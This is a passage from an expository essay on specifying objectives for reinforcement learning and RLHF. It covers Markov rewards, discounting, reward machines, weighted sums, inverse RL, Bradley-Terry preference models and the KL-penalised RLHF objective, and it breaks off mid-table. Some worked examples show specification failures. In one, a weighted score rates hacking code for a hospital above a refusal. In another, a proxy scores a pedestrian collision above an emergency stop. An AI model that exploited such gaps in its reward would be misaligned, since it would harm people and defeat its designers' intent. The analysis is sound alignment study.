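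Abel and colleagues prove that their version fails for every discount factor and every way of moving between the states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short argument for why this kind of failure doesn't depend on the timetable. With a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. If "always go left" and "always go right" are both optimal, then so is going left in some states and right in others. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

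The robot's owner can easily get around this by picking the left and rewarding only that. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for following a chosen policy and −1 for departing from it will express any single policy that fixes one action in each state. This does no harm if the sides are equally good. But if people in some buildings keep right, the owner has made in advance a choice that the robot should have made on site. Abel and colleagues prove a related limit, that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

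To see how often goals fail in this way, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so we can't use these shares to estimate how many human goals have a Markov reward. The paper's other result is more useful to a designer because it provides an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment and any listed set of acceptable policies, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

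### The Bellman equation

The restriction to Markov rewards makes it much easier to compute a good policy. If the best way to continue from a junction doesn't depend on how the taxi got there, one number per state is enough. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent acts as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

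Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each action, the sum averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the best action has the highest average. With 1,000 states, the algorithm has to find 1,000 values. Comparing every sequence of actions instead would mean checking about 95 trillion sequences with just five possible actions at each of 20 steps.

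The values appear on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm can start with a guess, put it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeat. A discount factor γ below 1 guarantees that this converges. If two guesses differ by at most 10 points in any state and γ = 0.9, they differ by at most 9 points after one update, because the rewards are identical and the values of the next states are multiplied by 0.9. Averaging over next states and choosing the best action can't widen that gap. The gap is at most 8.1 points after the next update, then 7.29, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, so every starting guess converges to the same values.

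Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. If no reward is larger than M, the total can't exceed

$$M + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \cdots = \frac{M}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100M when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 point per step forever and one that earns 2 points per step both have infinite returns, and the algorithm can't rank them by their totals.

These guarantees are weaker in practice than in theory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if it stores its estimates in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. Large problems need a neural network instead of the table, and the standard version of Q-learning with a network has no such guarantee.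 A designer who accepts a Markov reward to get the proof may then train the system with an algorithm that the proof doesn't cover.

### What discounting does to distant outcomes

With γ = 0.99, an outcome 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 1,000 steps the weight is about 0.00004. If the taxi makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds, so a crash worth −1,000 points that is 100 seconds away lowers the current return by less than 0.05 points.

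This may not matter if the taxi can still avoid the crash later, since the penalty counts for more as the crash gets closer. It matters most when the taxi makes the decisive choice early and can't undo it, as when it sets off with worn brakes.

The length of a time step also affects how far ahead the taxi plans. If an engineer changes the taxi from one decision a second to ten and leaves γ at 0.99, it will plan about a tenth as far ahead in real time, though nobody's values have changed. To give an outcome an hour away half its full weight at ten decisions a second, γ has to be about 0.99998, which makes the calculation slower. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds of updating are guaranteed to reduce the initial error to 1% of its size. With γ = 0.99998, the same guarantee requires about 230,000 rounds.

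Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a designer can replace discounting with a chance that the task ends at each step. A discount factor of 0.99, for example, has the same effect as a 1% chance of stopping after every step. If the task really has that chance of ending, the factor describes it correctly. Otherwise the factor is either a judgment that later outcomes matter less, which economists have long debated, or a convenience for the algorithm.

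A taxi trip that is sure to end needs no discounting. For tasks that go on forever, a designer can maximise the average reward per step, which weights all times equally. Abel and Ho report that average reward is harder to compute than discounted reward. Also, because the average is taken over infinitely many steps, rewards in any finite stretch have no effect on it. A policy that crashes every day for its first ten years and then drives perfectly has the same average reward as one that drives perfectly from the start.

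### Adding the past to the state

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that when a goal depends on the past, the designer can include more of the past in the state. For the taxi at the station, the state needs one extra entry recording whether there is a promise to keep. Leaving while a promise is outstanding and leaving without one are then different transitions and can have different rewards. For the delivery robot, the state needs an entry for the side it used in the last room. In both cases the reward is Markov again and the Bellman equation applies.

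Each extra yes-or-no entry can double the number of states, so twenty entries can multiply it by about a million. Recording the full history makes the number of states grow with every step. The policy also needs access to the entry. If the company's server stores the promise but the taxi doesn't have access to it, the taxi will receive penalties it can't predict.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory sufficient for tasks of fixed length. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step. For the taxi at the station, histories would fall into two groups, those with a promise outstanding and those without. This result doesn't make it much easier to find out what belongs in the memory, because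 to form the groups a designer has to know how the person ranks every plan after every history. Haskell's axioms even require the person to compare the same future after a traumatic past and after a happy one.

This repair is simple to set up for a chatbot, because a language model's state is usually the text of the conversation so far. A reward can therefore penalise an answer for contradicting an earlier one. It can't account for promises made in previous conversations unless someone adds them to the text. The model also has to learn which parts of a long history matter. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason to doubt that rewards based on unrestricted histories are a reasonable target for learning.

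### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps track of only certain events. It consists of a few states, rules for moving between them when an event occurs, and a reward function for each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of an agent that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the agent picks up coffee, the machine moves to another state, in which reaching the office earns 1 point and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward for reaching the office therefore depends on whether the agent has already picked up coffee.

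If the environment has 10,000 states and the machine has two that matter, pairing each environment state with each machine state gives an ordinary Markov task with 20,000 states. According to *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023), the agent can act optimally on discounted objectives using only the current pair. The machine can also speed up learning, because the agent can use the division of the task into stages, which isn't visible in a plain reward function.

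But these machines have a fixed amount of memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can't count without limit, so it can't give a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a place. It can count up to five by using a separate state for each number. If a dispatcher must track separate promises to 20 riders, the machine needs one state for each combination, again about a million. The original machines also produce only fixed rewards, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows random ones.

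The coffee task is also convenient because the agent can easily detect that it has reached the coffee, the office or a decoration. Many human values depend on things that are harder to detect. To use a reward machine for promises, a designer needs a detector that recognises when someone has made one, even if it is vague or half-implied, and the machine's memory doesn't help with that.

### Temporal logic

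Linear temporal logic is a formal language for rules about time that adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A designer can use it to require that if the taxi has promised to wait, it always stays until the rider boards. The formula is either true or false for each infinite sequence of events, and the objective is the probability that it is true.

Such a rule is easier to read than a table of penalties, and software can translate some formulas into reward machines. But the usual "until" also requires that the event eventually happens. If the rider takes a train home instead, a taxi that waits for her forever has broken the rule, just like one that drove off at once. And because the formula is only true or false, breaking one promise counts the same as breaking fifty. A designer who cares how many promises are broken needs a measure that counts them.

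### Carrying a running total

Some goals depend on a total rather than on particular events. A rider might want to keep her monthly taxi spending below $50. Whether the next $10 trip is acceptable depends on what she has already spent, so the state has to include that amount. Abel and Ho cite work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on stock-augmented decision-making, in which the agent takes a running quantity, the "stock", into account when it chooses. This method handles goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Recording spending to the nearest cent up to $50 multiplies the number of states by about 5,000, unless the designer approximates.

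A risk-averse agent may also need to keep a running total of its rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose each first reward is equally likely, and the objective is the average total minus a penalty for variance, which measures how much the total fluctuates. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but the agent must remember its first reward to do so. No Markov reward on the original states makes this the best policy, because the best policy for a Markov reward never needs that memory.

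### Choosing a language for goals

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing an objective, including most of those above. In the paper, one format is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express a task that the other two can't. A few very general formats, such as an arbitrary ranking of all policies, can express everything the narrower ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no one can optimise these efficiently in general.

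Abel and Ho describe the choice using a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. They treat a reward function as the form of a goal, and the preferences over policies that it produces as the goal's meaning. Goals with nearly the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to use. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to similar behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because you only have to think of one dish to cook rather than all the restaurants to avoid.

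Abel and Ho also suggest that researchers may have chosen the rules for combining rewards to make values easy to compute. The Bellman equation fits this explanation well, but their survey of goal languages complicates it. They list average reward, some risk-sensitive objectives and objectives with constraints as more expressive than Markov rewards, and all of these still support dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve Bellman-style equations. The need for an efficient algorithm therefore doesn't by itself explain why discounted Markov rewards became standard. The extra difficulty of some alternatives and the many existing methods built for Markov rewards probably also contributed.

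The assumption can also remain when the rewards are learned from people. Subramani and colleagues point out that many methods for doing this fit a function that takes a single transition and returns a number. If the people were judging whether the taxi kept its promises, such a function cannot represent what they meant, however many judgments they provide.

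## Combining several values into one score

A taxi trip can be quick, cheap, smooth and safe to different degrees, so a designer who wants one reward has to decide how these values combine. Researchers call this step scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n$$

Here x_i measures how the trip does on value i, and w_i is the number of points each unit is worth. If each minute subtracts 1 point and each hard brake subtracts 3, one more hard brake raises the score whenever it saves more than three minutes. This holds for a trip of any length, with any number of hard brakes already in it.

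### When a weighted sum fits

An additive function is slightly more general, because it gives each value its own curve:

$$U(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \cdots + u_n(x_n)$$

The thirtieth minute of delay can then lower the score more than the first, but the effect of delay still can't depend on how smooth the ride is. A weighted sum is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when an additive function can represent someone's ranking of outcomes that involve no uncertainty. The main condition is preferential independence. For example, if two trips have the same price, which one the rider prefers must not depend on what that price is. If at least three values matter and the same holds for every group of values on which two trips might be equal, then an additive function exists, given technical conditions such as continuity. Having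 only two values requires a further condition.

Lotteries require a stronger condition, additive independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Under this condition, preferences between lotteries depend only on the separate chances for each value, not on how the values occur together. One can test this by offering a rider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her either a short smooth trip or a long rough one, and the second gives her either a short rough trip or a long smooth one. Both bets carry a 50% chance of a long trip and a 50% chance of a rough one, so every additive function scores them equally. But if roughness takes 1 point off a five-minute trip and 12 points off an hour's trip, she loses an average of 6 points to roughness with the first bet and only half a point with the second, so she prefers the second.

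The designer can repair this by adding a measurement, minutes of rough riding, at 0.2 points per minute. The reward is then linear again, in a longer list of measurements. The hard part is knowing what to add, because ten values form 1,013 combinations of two or more that might interact, including 45 pairs.

Whether one value makes an outcome better or worse sometimes depends on another. A confident tone improves a chatbot's answer if the answer is true and makes it worse if it is false. An additive function with a single term for tone can't score confidence above hesitancy in the first case and below it in the second.

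### Why Ng and Russell used linear rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably maximising it. An influential early paper on it, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is also a common source for the choice of linear rewards. For a small, finite set of states, its method allows any table of rewards. The linear form comes in only for large or infinite state spaces. According to Juneja (2020), who summarised the paper, the most general solution there would need variational calculus, the mathematics of optimising over whole functions, and Ng and Russell considered this algorithmically problematic. They therefore wrote the reward as

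$$R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \cdots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s)$$

where the designer picks the features φ beforehand and only the weights α are unknown.

This makes the search much easier because expected returns become linear in the weights too. Suppose a driver's usual route averages 25 minutes and one hard brake, and an alternative averages 20 minutes and three hard brakes. If each minute carries a penalty of a and each hard brake a penalty of b, the usual route is at least as good when 25a + b ≤ 20a + 3b, or 5a ≤ 2b. Each alternative policy adds one such inequality, and standard linear programming software can handle thousands of them.

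Shi and Knox credit Ng and Russell with arguing that linear rewards are necessary for computational feasibility and generally sufficient. The claim that they are generally sufficient looks too strong. Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the same paper, explains that a linear form may be unable to express every reward function, so Ng and Russell let the algorithm break some of the inequalities at a penalty. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also describe the penalty as a precaution in case no weights make the observed behaviour optimal. The original case for linearity was therefore mostly about computation. Shi and Knox are right that features can represent curves and interactions, as the rough minutes did, but someone still has to think of those features.

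### From objectives to weights

In Shi and Knox's procedure, the designer starts with the objectives people list for a task and asks why each one matters. For driving, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes because it saves money, and driving safely and smoothly because it reduces collisions and discomfort. The designer repeats the question until the answers are fundamental objectives, then finds measurable variables to stand for them.

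This usually produces more variables than the reward needs, so the next step is to prune the list using a diagram of what causes what. Measuring all the causes of a variable can replace measuring the variable itself. If speed and following distance were the only causes of hard braking, a designer could measure those two instead. An efficient algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers the whole list. But the diagram has to include every cause, and children who run into the road also cause hard braking. Replacing a variable with its causes can also make the reward nonlinear. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a reward that is linear in speed can't match one that is linear in braking distance.

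The last step fits the weights by asking someone to compare imaginary trips. Suppose the remaining variables are price, minutes and hard brakes. Only the ratios between weights matter, so let a dollar cost 1 point, a minute t points and a hard brake h points. The designer assumes at the start that t lies between 0 and 2 and h between 0 and 4, which is a rectangle with an area of 8. Three invented answers then narrow it down:

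| Question to the rider | Answer | What follows | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $10 more to arrive 10 minutes sooner? | No | 10t ≤ 10, so t ≤ 1 | 4 |
| Would you pay $2 more to avoid one hard brake? | Yes | h ≥ 2 | 2 |
| Would you accept one more hard brake to arrive 6 minutes sooner? | No | h ≥ 6t | 1 |

Each question splits the remaining region with a straight line through its middle, and the answer rules out one side. After three questions the centre of the region is at about t = 0.26 and h = 3.11, so a reasonable reward for a trip is minus its price in dollars, minus 0.26 per minute, minus 3.11 per hard brake. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and each further digit of precision takes about as many questions as the one before.

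Every line passes through the region, so some weights remain whichever answer the rider gives. Shi and Knox count this freedom from contradictions as an advantage, but it also means the procedure can't reveal that a weighted sum is the wrong model. A rider who barely notices the first hard brake but is frightened by the fifth will still end up with a set of weights. Mistakes are also permanent. If her true h is 1.5 and a careless answer to the second question rules it out, no later answer can restore it. Shi and Knox prove how the method performs when the answers are right, but they don't report trying it on people.

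The questions can't correct a badly chosen variable either. Shi and Knox, for example, use peak acceleration as a stand-in for collisions. Suppose a 1,800 kg taxi hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second without braking. The taxi loses only about 0.4 metres per second, and if the impact lasts a tenth of a second, its deceleration peaks at roughly 6 m/s². An emergency stop that avoids the pedestrian takes about 8 m/s², so the collision scores better than the stop. Peak acceleration mostly measures what happens to people inside the car. A rider comparing 6 with 8 will prefer 6, since she can't tell from either number that the taxi hit someone. When a variable is easy to game, Shi and Knox recommend using several together, which would help here if one of them detected contact with people.

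### An option that no weights select

Even with accurate measurements, fixed weights rule out some reasonable choices. Suppose three routes get scores for speed and comfort. Route A is fast and rough at (1, 0), route B is slow and smooth at (0, 1), and route C is a compromise at (0.4, 0.4). If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

$$U(A) = w, \qquad U(B) = 1-w, \qquad U(C) = 0.4$$

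The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never wins. Many riders would still choose it, and neither of the other routes matches it on both values. C is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning no available option is better on one value without being worse on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, a weighted sum can find only options on the convex hull, the boundary that a rubber band would follow if stretched round all the options. C lies inside that boundary. If C scored 0.6 on both values, it would lie outside the line from A to B and would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

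A weighted sum doesn't need to be able to select C if the taxi may randomise and only averages matter. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than C on both values. The possible averages then include the whole line from A to B, and every Pareto-optimal average is a best choice for some set of weights. However, at w = 0.5, A, B and the coin toss all score 0.5, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may pick A every time instead of tossing the coin.

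People may not want the average. A commuter who makes the trip 200 times a year might be happy to alternate between fast rides and comfortable ones. Someone with a sore neck and a train to catch makes the trip once, and the coin toss will leave them either missing the train or in pain. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of speed plus the square root of comfort. C then gives 1.26, and the coin toss gives 1 whichever way it lands. The coin toss gives 1.41 if the formula is applied to its average speed and comfort instead. So the toss is better than C if only averages over many trips count, and worse if each trip has to be acceptable. Averages suit things that accumulate for the same person, such as money and travel time, but not injuries, because extra care for one pedestrian does nothing for another whom the taxi has hit.

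### Trading safety for helpfulness

In a weighted sum, a gain on one value can offset a loss on any other, at a rate set by the weights. Suppose a chatbot's answers are scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety, and the total is helpfulness plus five times safety. A user asks for code to break into a hospital's network. A polite refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a total of 6. Working code scores 9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a higher total of 9. Bao and colleagues use the term "hierarchical collapse" for this problem, where a high enough score on one value offsets a severe violation of another.

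Raising the safety weight from 5 to 20 fixes this case, because helpfulness can never make up 20 points. So a weighted sum can rule out definite violations if scores have a maximum. It is harder to rule out violations that are only possible. The weight has to exceed 10 million for a one-in-a-million chance of a violation to outweigh 10 points of helpfulness. An error of 0.001 in the safety score would then change the total by 10,000 points, and helpfulness would hardly affect which answer wins.

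Bao and colleagues have less evidence that weighted sums cause failures in practice. They cite studies in which about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. But a model can pick up insecure habits by imitating insecure code, whatever its reward. They also gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses dealt with the difficulty properly, for instance by asking whether the user had authorisation. Including partial successes, the figure was 27.2%. The pilot doesn't compare models trained on different kinds of objective, so we can't tell from it whether a different objective would have helped.

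### Alternatives to fixed weights

Designers have several other ways to combine values, and each protects something different.

| Method | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | A limit that no gain elsewhere can buy | No exceptions, and sometimes no policy that meets it |
| Strict priority ordering | The first value, completely | Later values matter only when there is an exact tie |
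| Threshold, then other values | A minimum level of the first value | No credit for doing better than the minimum |
| Soft maximin | Whichever value is doing worst | The result depends on units and zero points |
| Vector of rewards | A record of which value lost out | Someone still has to choose |

A constraint limits the amount of risk, whereas a weight sets how much risk counts against other values. With a crash penalty of 10,000 points, the cautious taxi policy scored 74.0 and the brisk one 69.9. If heavy traffic stretches the cautious trip from 25 minutes to 45 but doesn't affect the brisk one, the cautious score falls to 54.0. The brisk policy then scores higher under the same penalty, although it crashes ten times as often. A constraint of at most one crash in 5,000 trips selects the cautious policy in both cases. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav,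 Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that constraints can produce behaviour that is hard to express with a reward function alone.

Whether the constraint gives the better answer depends on why the rider is in a hurry. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints From Demonstrations* uses the example of breaking the speed limit in an emergency, which a hard rule forbids even if a passenger is dying. A soft constraint allows some violations, for example by limiting their average number. However, the average can hide differences in risk between parts of a city. A taxi service meets a limit of one crash in 5,000 trips if it never crashes in four fifths of the city and crashes once in 1,000 trips in the rest.

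A strict ordering goes further than a constraint. As the discussion of continuity showed, a rider who put the risk of death strictly first would never travel. The designer can soften the ordering with a threshold, treating every risk below one in 5,000 as equally good and then comparing speed. If fog makes that level unreachable, the constrained problem has no solution, but the threshold method still picks the safest policy available. One weakness of the method is that it counts a risk just under one in 5,000 the same as one in a billion. In simulations, some agents with thresholds have also stopped doing anything useful when they were likely to cross the threshold.

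Plain maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest, so it chooses C over A and B. It would also choose (0.4, 0.4) over (0.39, 100), which few people would. Soft maximin applies a function to each score x that falls steeply for losses and flattens for gains, such as 1 − e^(−x), and adds up the results. A loss of 3 on one value then subtracts about 19 points, while no gain on another value can add more than 1. C gets 0.66, and A and B get 0.63 each. But if the designer halves all the scores by changing the units, C gets 0.36 and the other two get 0.39 each. The ranking therefore depends on the units, and the designer can't determine the right units from the routes themselves.

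### One number or a linear one

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence, and that even if it could, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable. Both papers could be partly right, because the first is mainly about what reward can produce and much of the second is about what is safe to build.

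People who object to a "scalar" score may be objecting to a linear formula or to the use of a single number. No weighted sum selects route C, but the square-root formula does, and it still gives each route a single number, so C is an objection only to linear scores. The same is true of values that interact, such as tone and truth. A single number does fail for absolute priorities, which violate continuity, and for values that a person can't compare at all.

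Non-linear scores can represent more than weighted sums but are rarely used, partly because of how rewards add up over time. Suppose the first half of a trip scores (1, 0) on two values and the second half scores (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), so the lower total is 1. But taking the lower score in each half and adding the results gives 0. A weighted sum gives 1 either way, because the halves score w and 1 − w, and the totals score w + (1 − w). The designer can therefore give the taxi a weighted sum step by step, as an ordinary Markov reward. A non-linear score of the totals generally requires the taxi to keep a running total for each value, which multiplies the number of states, as the rider's monthly budget did.

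A system can also learn a separate reward for each value and still combine them linearly. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. For every pair of courses of action, a person judges which is better overall and which is better on each value, so four values require five judgments per pair. Because the rewards are separate, anyone can see how a policy does on each value and change the weights without the system having to relearn what the values mean. However, the method chooses a policy using a weighted sum of the rewards, an assumption taken from earlier work. If routes A, B and C were the only options, it would never choose C, even though it would record C's balanced scores accurately.

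## Inferring the objective from human choices

The methods so far require a person to name the things that matter, even when the weights come from that person's answers. This is easy in chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0 (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). It is much harder for a taxi or a chatbot, which can get into more situations than anyone could score. A designer can instead observe what people choose and estimate an objective that would explain those choices.

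### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, there are always many rewards that can explain the same behaviour. The driver whose usual route took 25 minutes with one hard brake showed only that 5a ≤ 2b, where a is the penalty per minute and b the penalty per hard brake. Penalties of 1 and 3 satisfy this, as do 1 and 300, and zero and zero. A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is always a possible answer, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

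These rewards imply different choices when a new road opens. Suppose it takes 60 minutes with no hard braking. With penalties of 1 per minute and 3 per hard braking, the usual route loses 28 points and the new one loses 60, so the driver should keep to her usual route. With penalties of 1 and 300, the usual route loses 325 points and she should switch. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat an observation from 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. Seeing the same driver on many road networks would help, but only if she drove optimally on all of them.

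*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* chooses the candidate reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but maximizing the margin is a convention and can mislead. With only the two original routes and penalties capped at 10, the margin 2b − 5a is widest when b is 10 and a is 0, which would imply that the driver doesn't mind delay at all.

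### From choice rates to rewards

Real drivers are also inconsistent, so later methods assume that people choose better options more often rather than always. For choices between two options, the usual version is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(A)-r(B))\big)}$$

Solving for the rewards gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)), which turns any choice rate into a reward gap.

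| Share choosing A | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Comparisons identify only the gaps between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 100 to every reward would leave all the choice rates unchanged. The gaps also add up, which gives a designer a prediction to test. If 90% of people choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, the gap between A and C is 4.39, and 98.8% should choose A over C.

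A reward gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose 99% of raters reject an answer with a glaring typo in favour of a clean copy, but only 60% notice and reject one with a slightly wrong drug dose. The reward gap for the typo is then about eleven times as large as the gap for the wrong dose.

Engineers usually build a reward model for a chatbot by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to make those choices as probable as possible. They collect comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob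 Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that this may have changed and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second, but we can't tell from the choice whether they preferred it for its accuracy, caution or length.

### The RLHF objective

The final training step in RLHF maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

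Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the chatbot in training and π_ref the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over π's answers. The number τ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, their rewards are 2.20 and 0, and τ is 1. Always giving A earns 2.20 with a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.50. Giving A 90% of the time earns 1.98 with a penalty of 0.37, for a total of 1.61, the highest possible. Halving τ would raise the best share for A to 98.8%. The human choices don't determine τ, so the designer must choose it.

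The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, and a chatbot that moves too far from the starting model may exploit the reward model's errors. But the penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of good answers that the starting model rarely gave. If the starting model had given A 0.1% of the time, the same training with τ = 1 would raise that only to about 0.9%.

Liu and colleagues mention another common simplification, treating each prompt as independent of the others. If an answer confuses the user and leads to a worse conversation later, the objective omits that harm unless the raters foresaw it.

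### What the choice model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model is easy to fit because it makes four convenient assumptions about people:

- Each answer has one reward on one stable scale. If raters want different things, the model treats them as one person who sometimes slips.
- Errors are random, and more common when two answers are close in quality. A tired rater who clicks on the left-hand answer for half an hour doesn't err in this way.
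- No bias consistently favours one kind of answer. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the model learns to pay 0.41 points for the extra length. A million more comparisons would only make that figure more precise.
- The context doesn't matter, including what the rater read just before. Yet even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values.

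Designers can reduce some of these problems. For example, they can show the answers in random order to cancel out a habit of choosing whichever comes first. They can do this because they already regard the habit as an error. A preference for longer answers is harder to classify, since some people do want more detail.

### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which choices were errors. They describe a person as a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

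A rider keeps missing her train, and four explanations fit everything she does. She may want to catch it but underestimate how long the journey to the station takes. She may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. She may want to do exactly what she does and plan perfectly. Or she may want to miss the train, but have a planner that reverses her wishes and then underestimates the journey in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

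Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any reward and planner that fit the behaviour can together generate it, so describing them can't take a much shorter program than describing the behaviour. "She wants nothing" and "she wants exactly what she does" each need only a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either.

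They don't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they give reasons to expect it. The sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the sensible explanation being longer.

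Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, will let us infer what people want. If we assume that people usually act for their goals rather than against them, we can rule out the rider who wants to miss her train. We can rule out the rider who wants nothing if we assume that someone who curses herself afterwards has made a mistake.

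Even an easy case needs such an assumption. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's cards are weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his cards are stronger. Watching her play when she knows his cards would show which goal she has, but only if we assume that she then acts on it.

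The reply succeeds against the strongest reading of the result, because nobody infers rewards without assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, which rules out the opposite reward. Modest assumptions help less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais gambles in 1974, people differed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who treats the common Allais choices as errors will infer different values from one who treats them as evidence of a real concern about risk.

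### A reward that pays for the means

People also choose things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can badly mislead a system that learns from people's choices. The paper's example has three states, which we can turn into a taxi's working day.

While the taxi waits, it has a 1% chance of a booking at each step. Once booked, it drives empty to the rider for one step, completes the trip in the next and goes back to waiting. It can instead keep driving around empty and never pick the rider up. The value of a state is how much better off the taxi is there than in the waiting state, counting everything that follows if it acts well.

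| State | True reward per step | Value |
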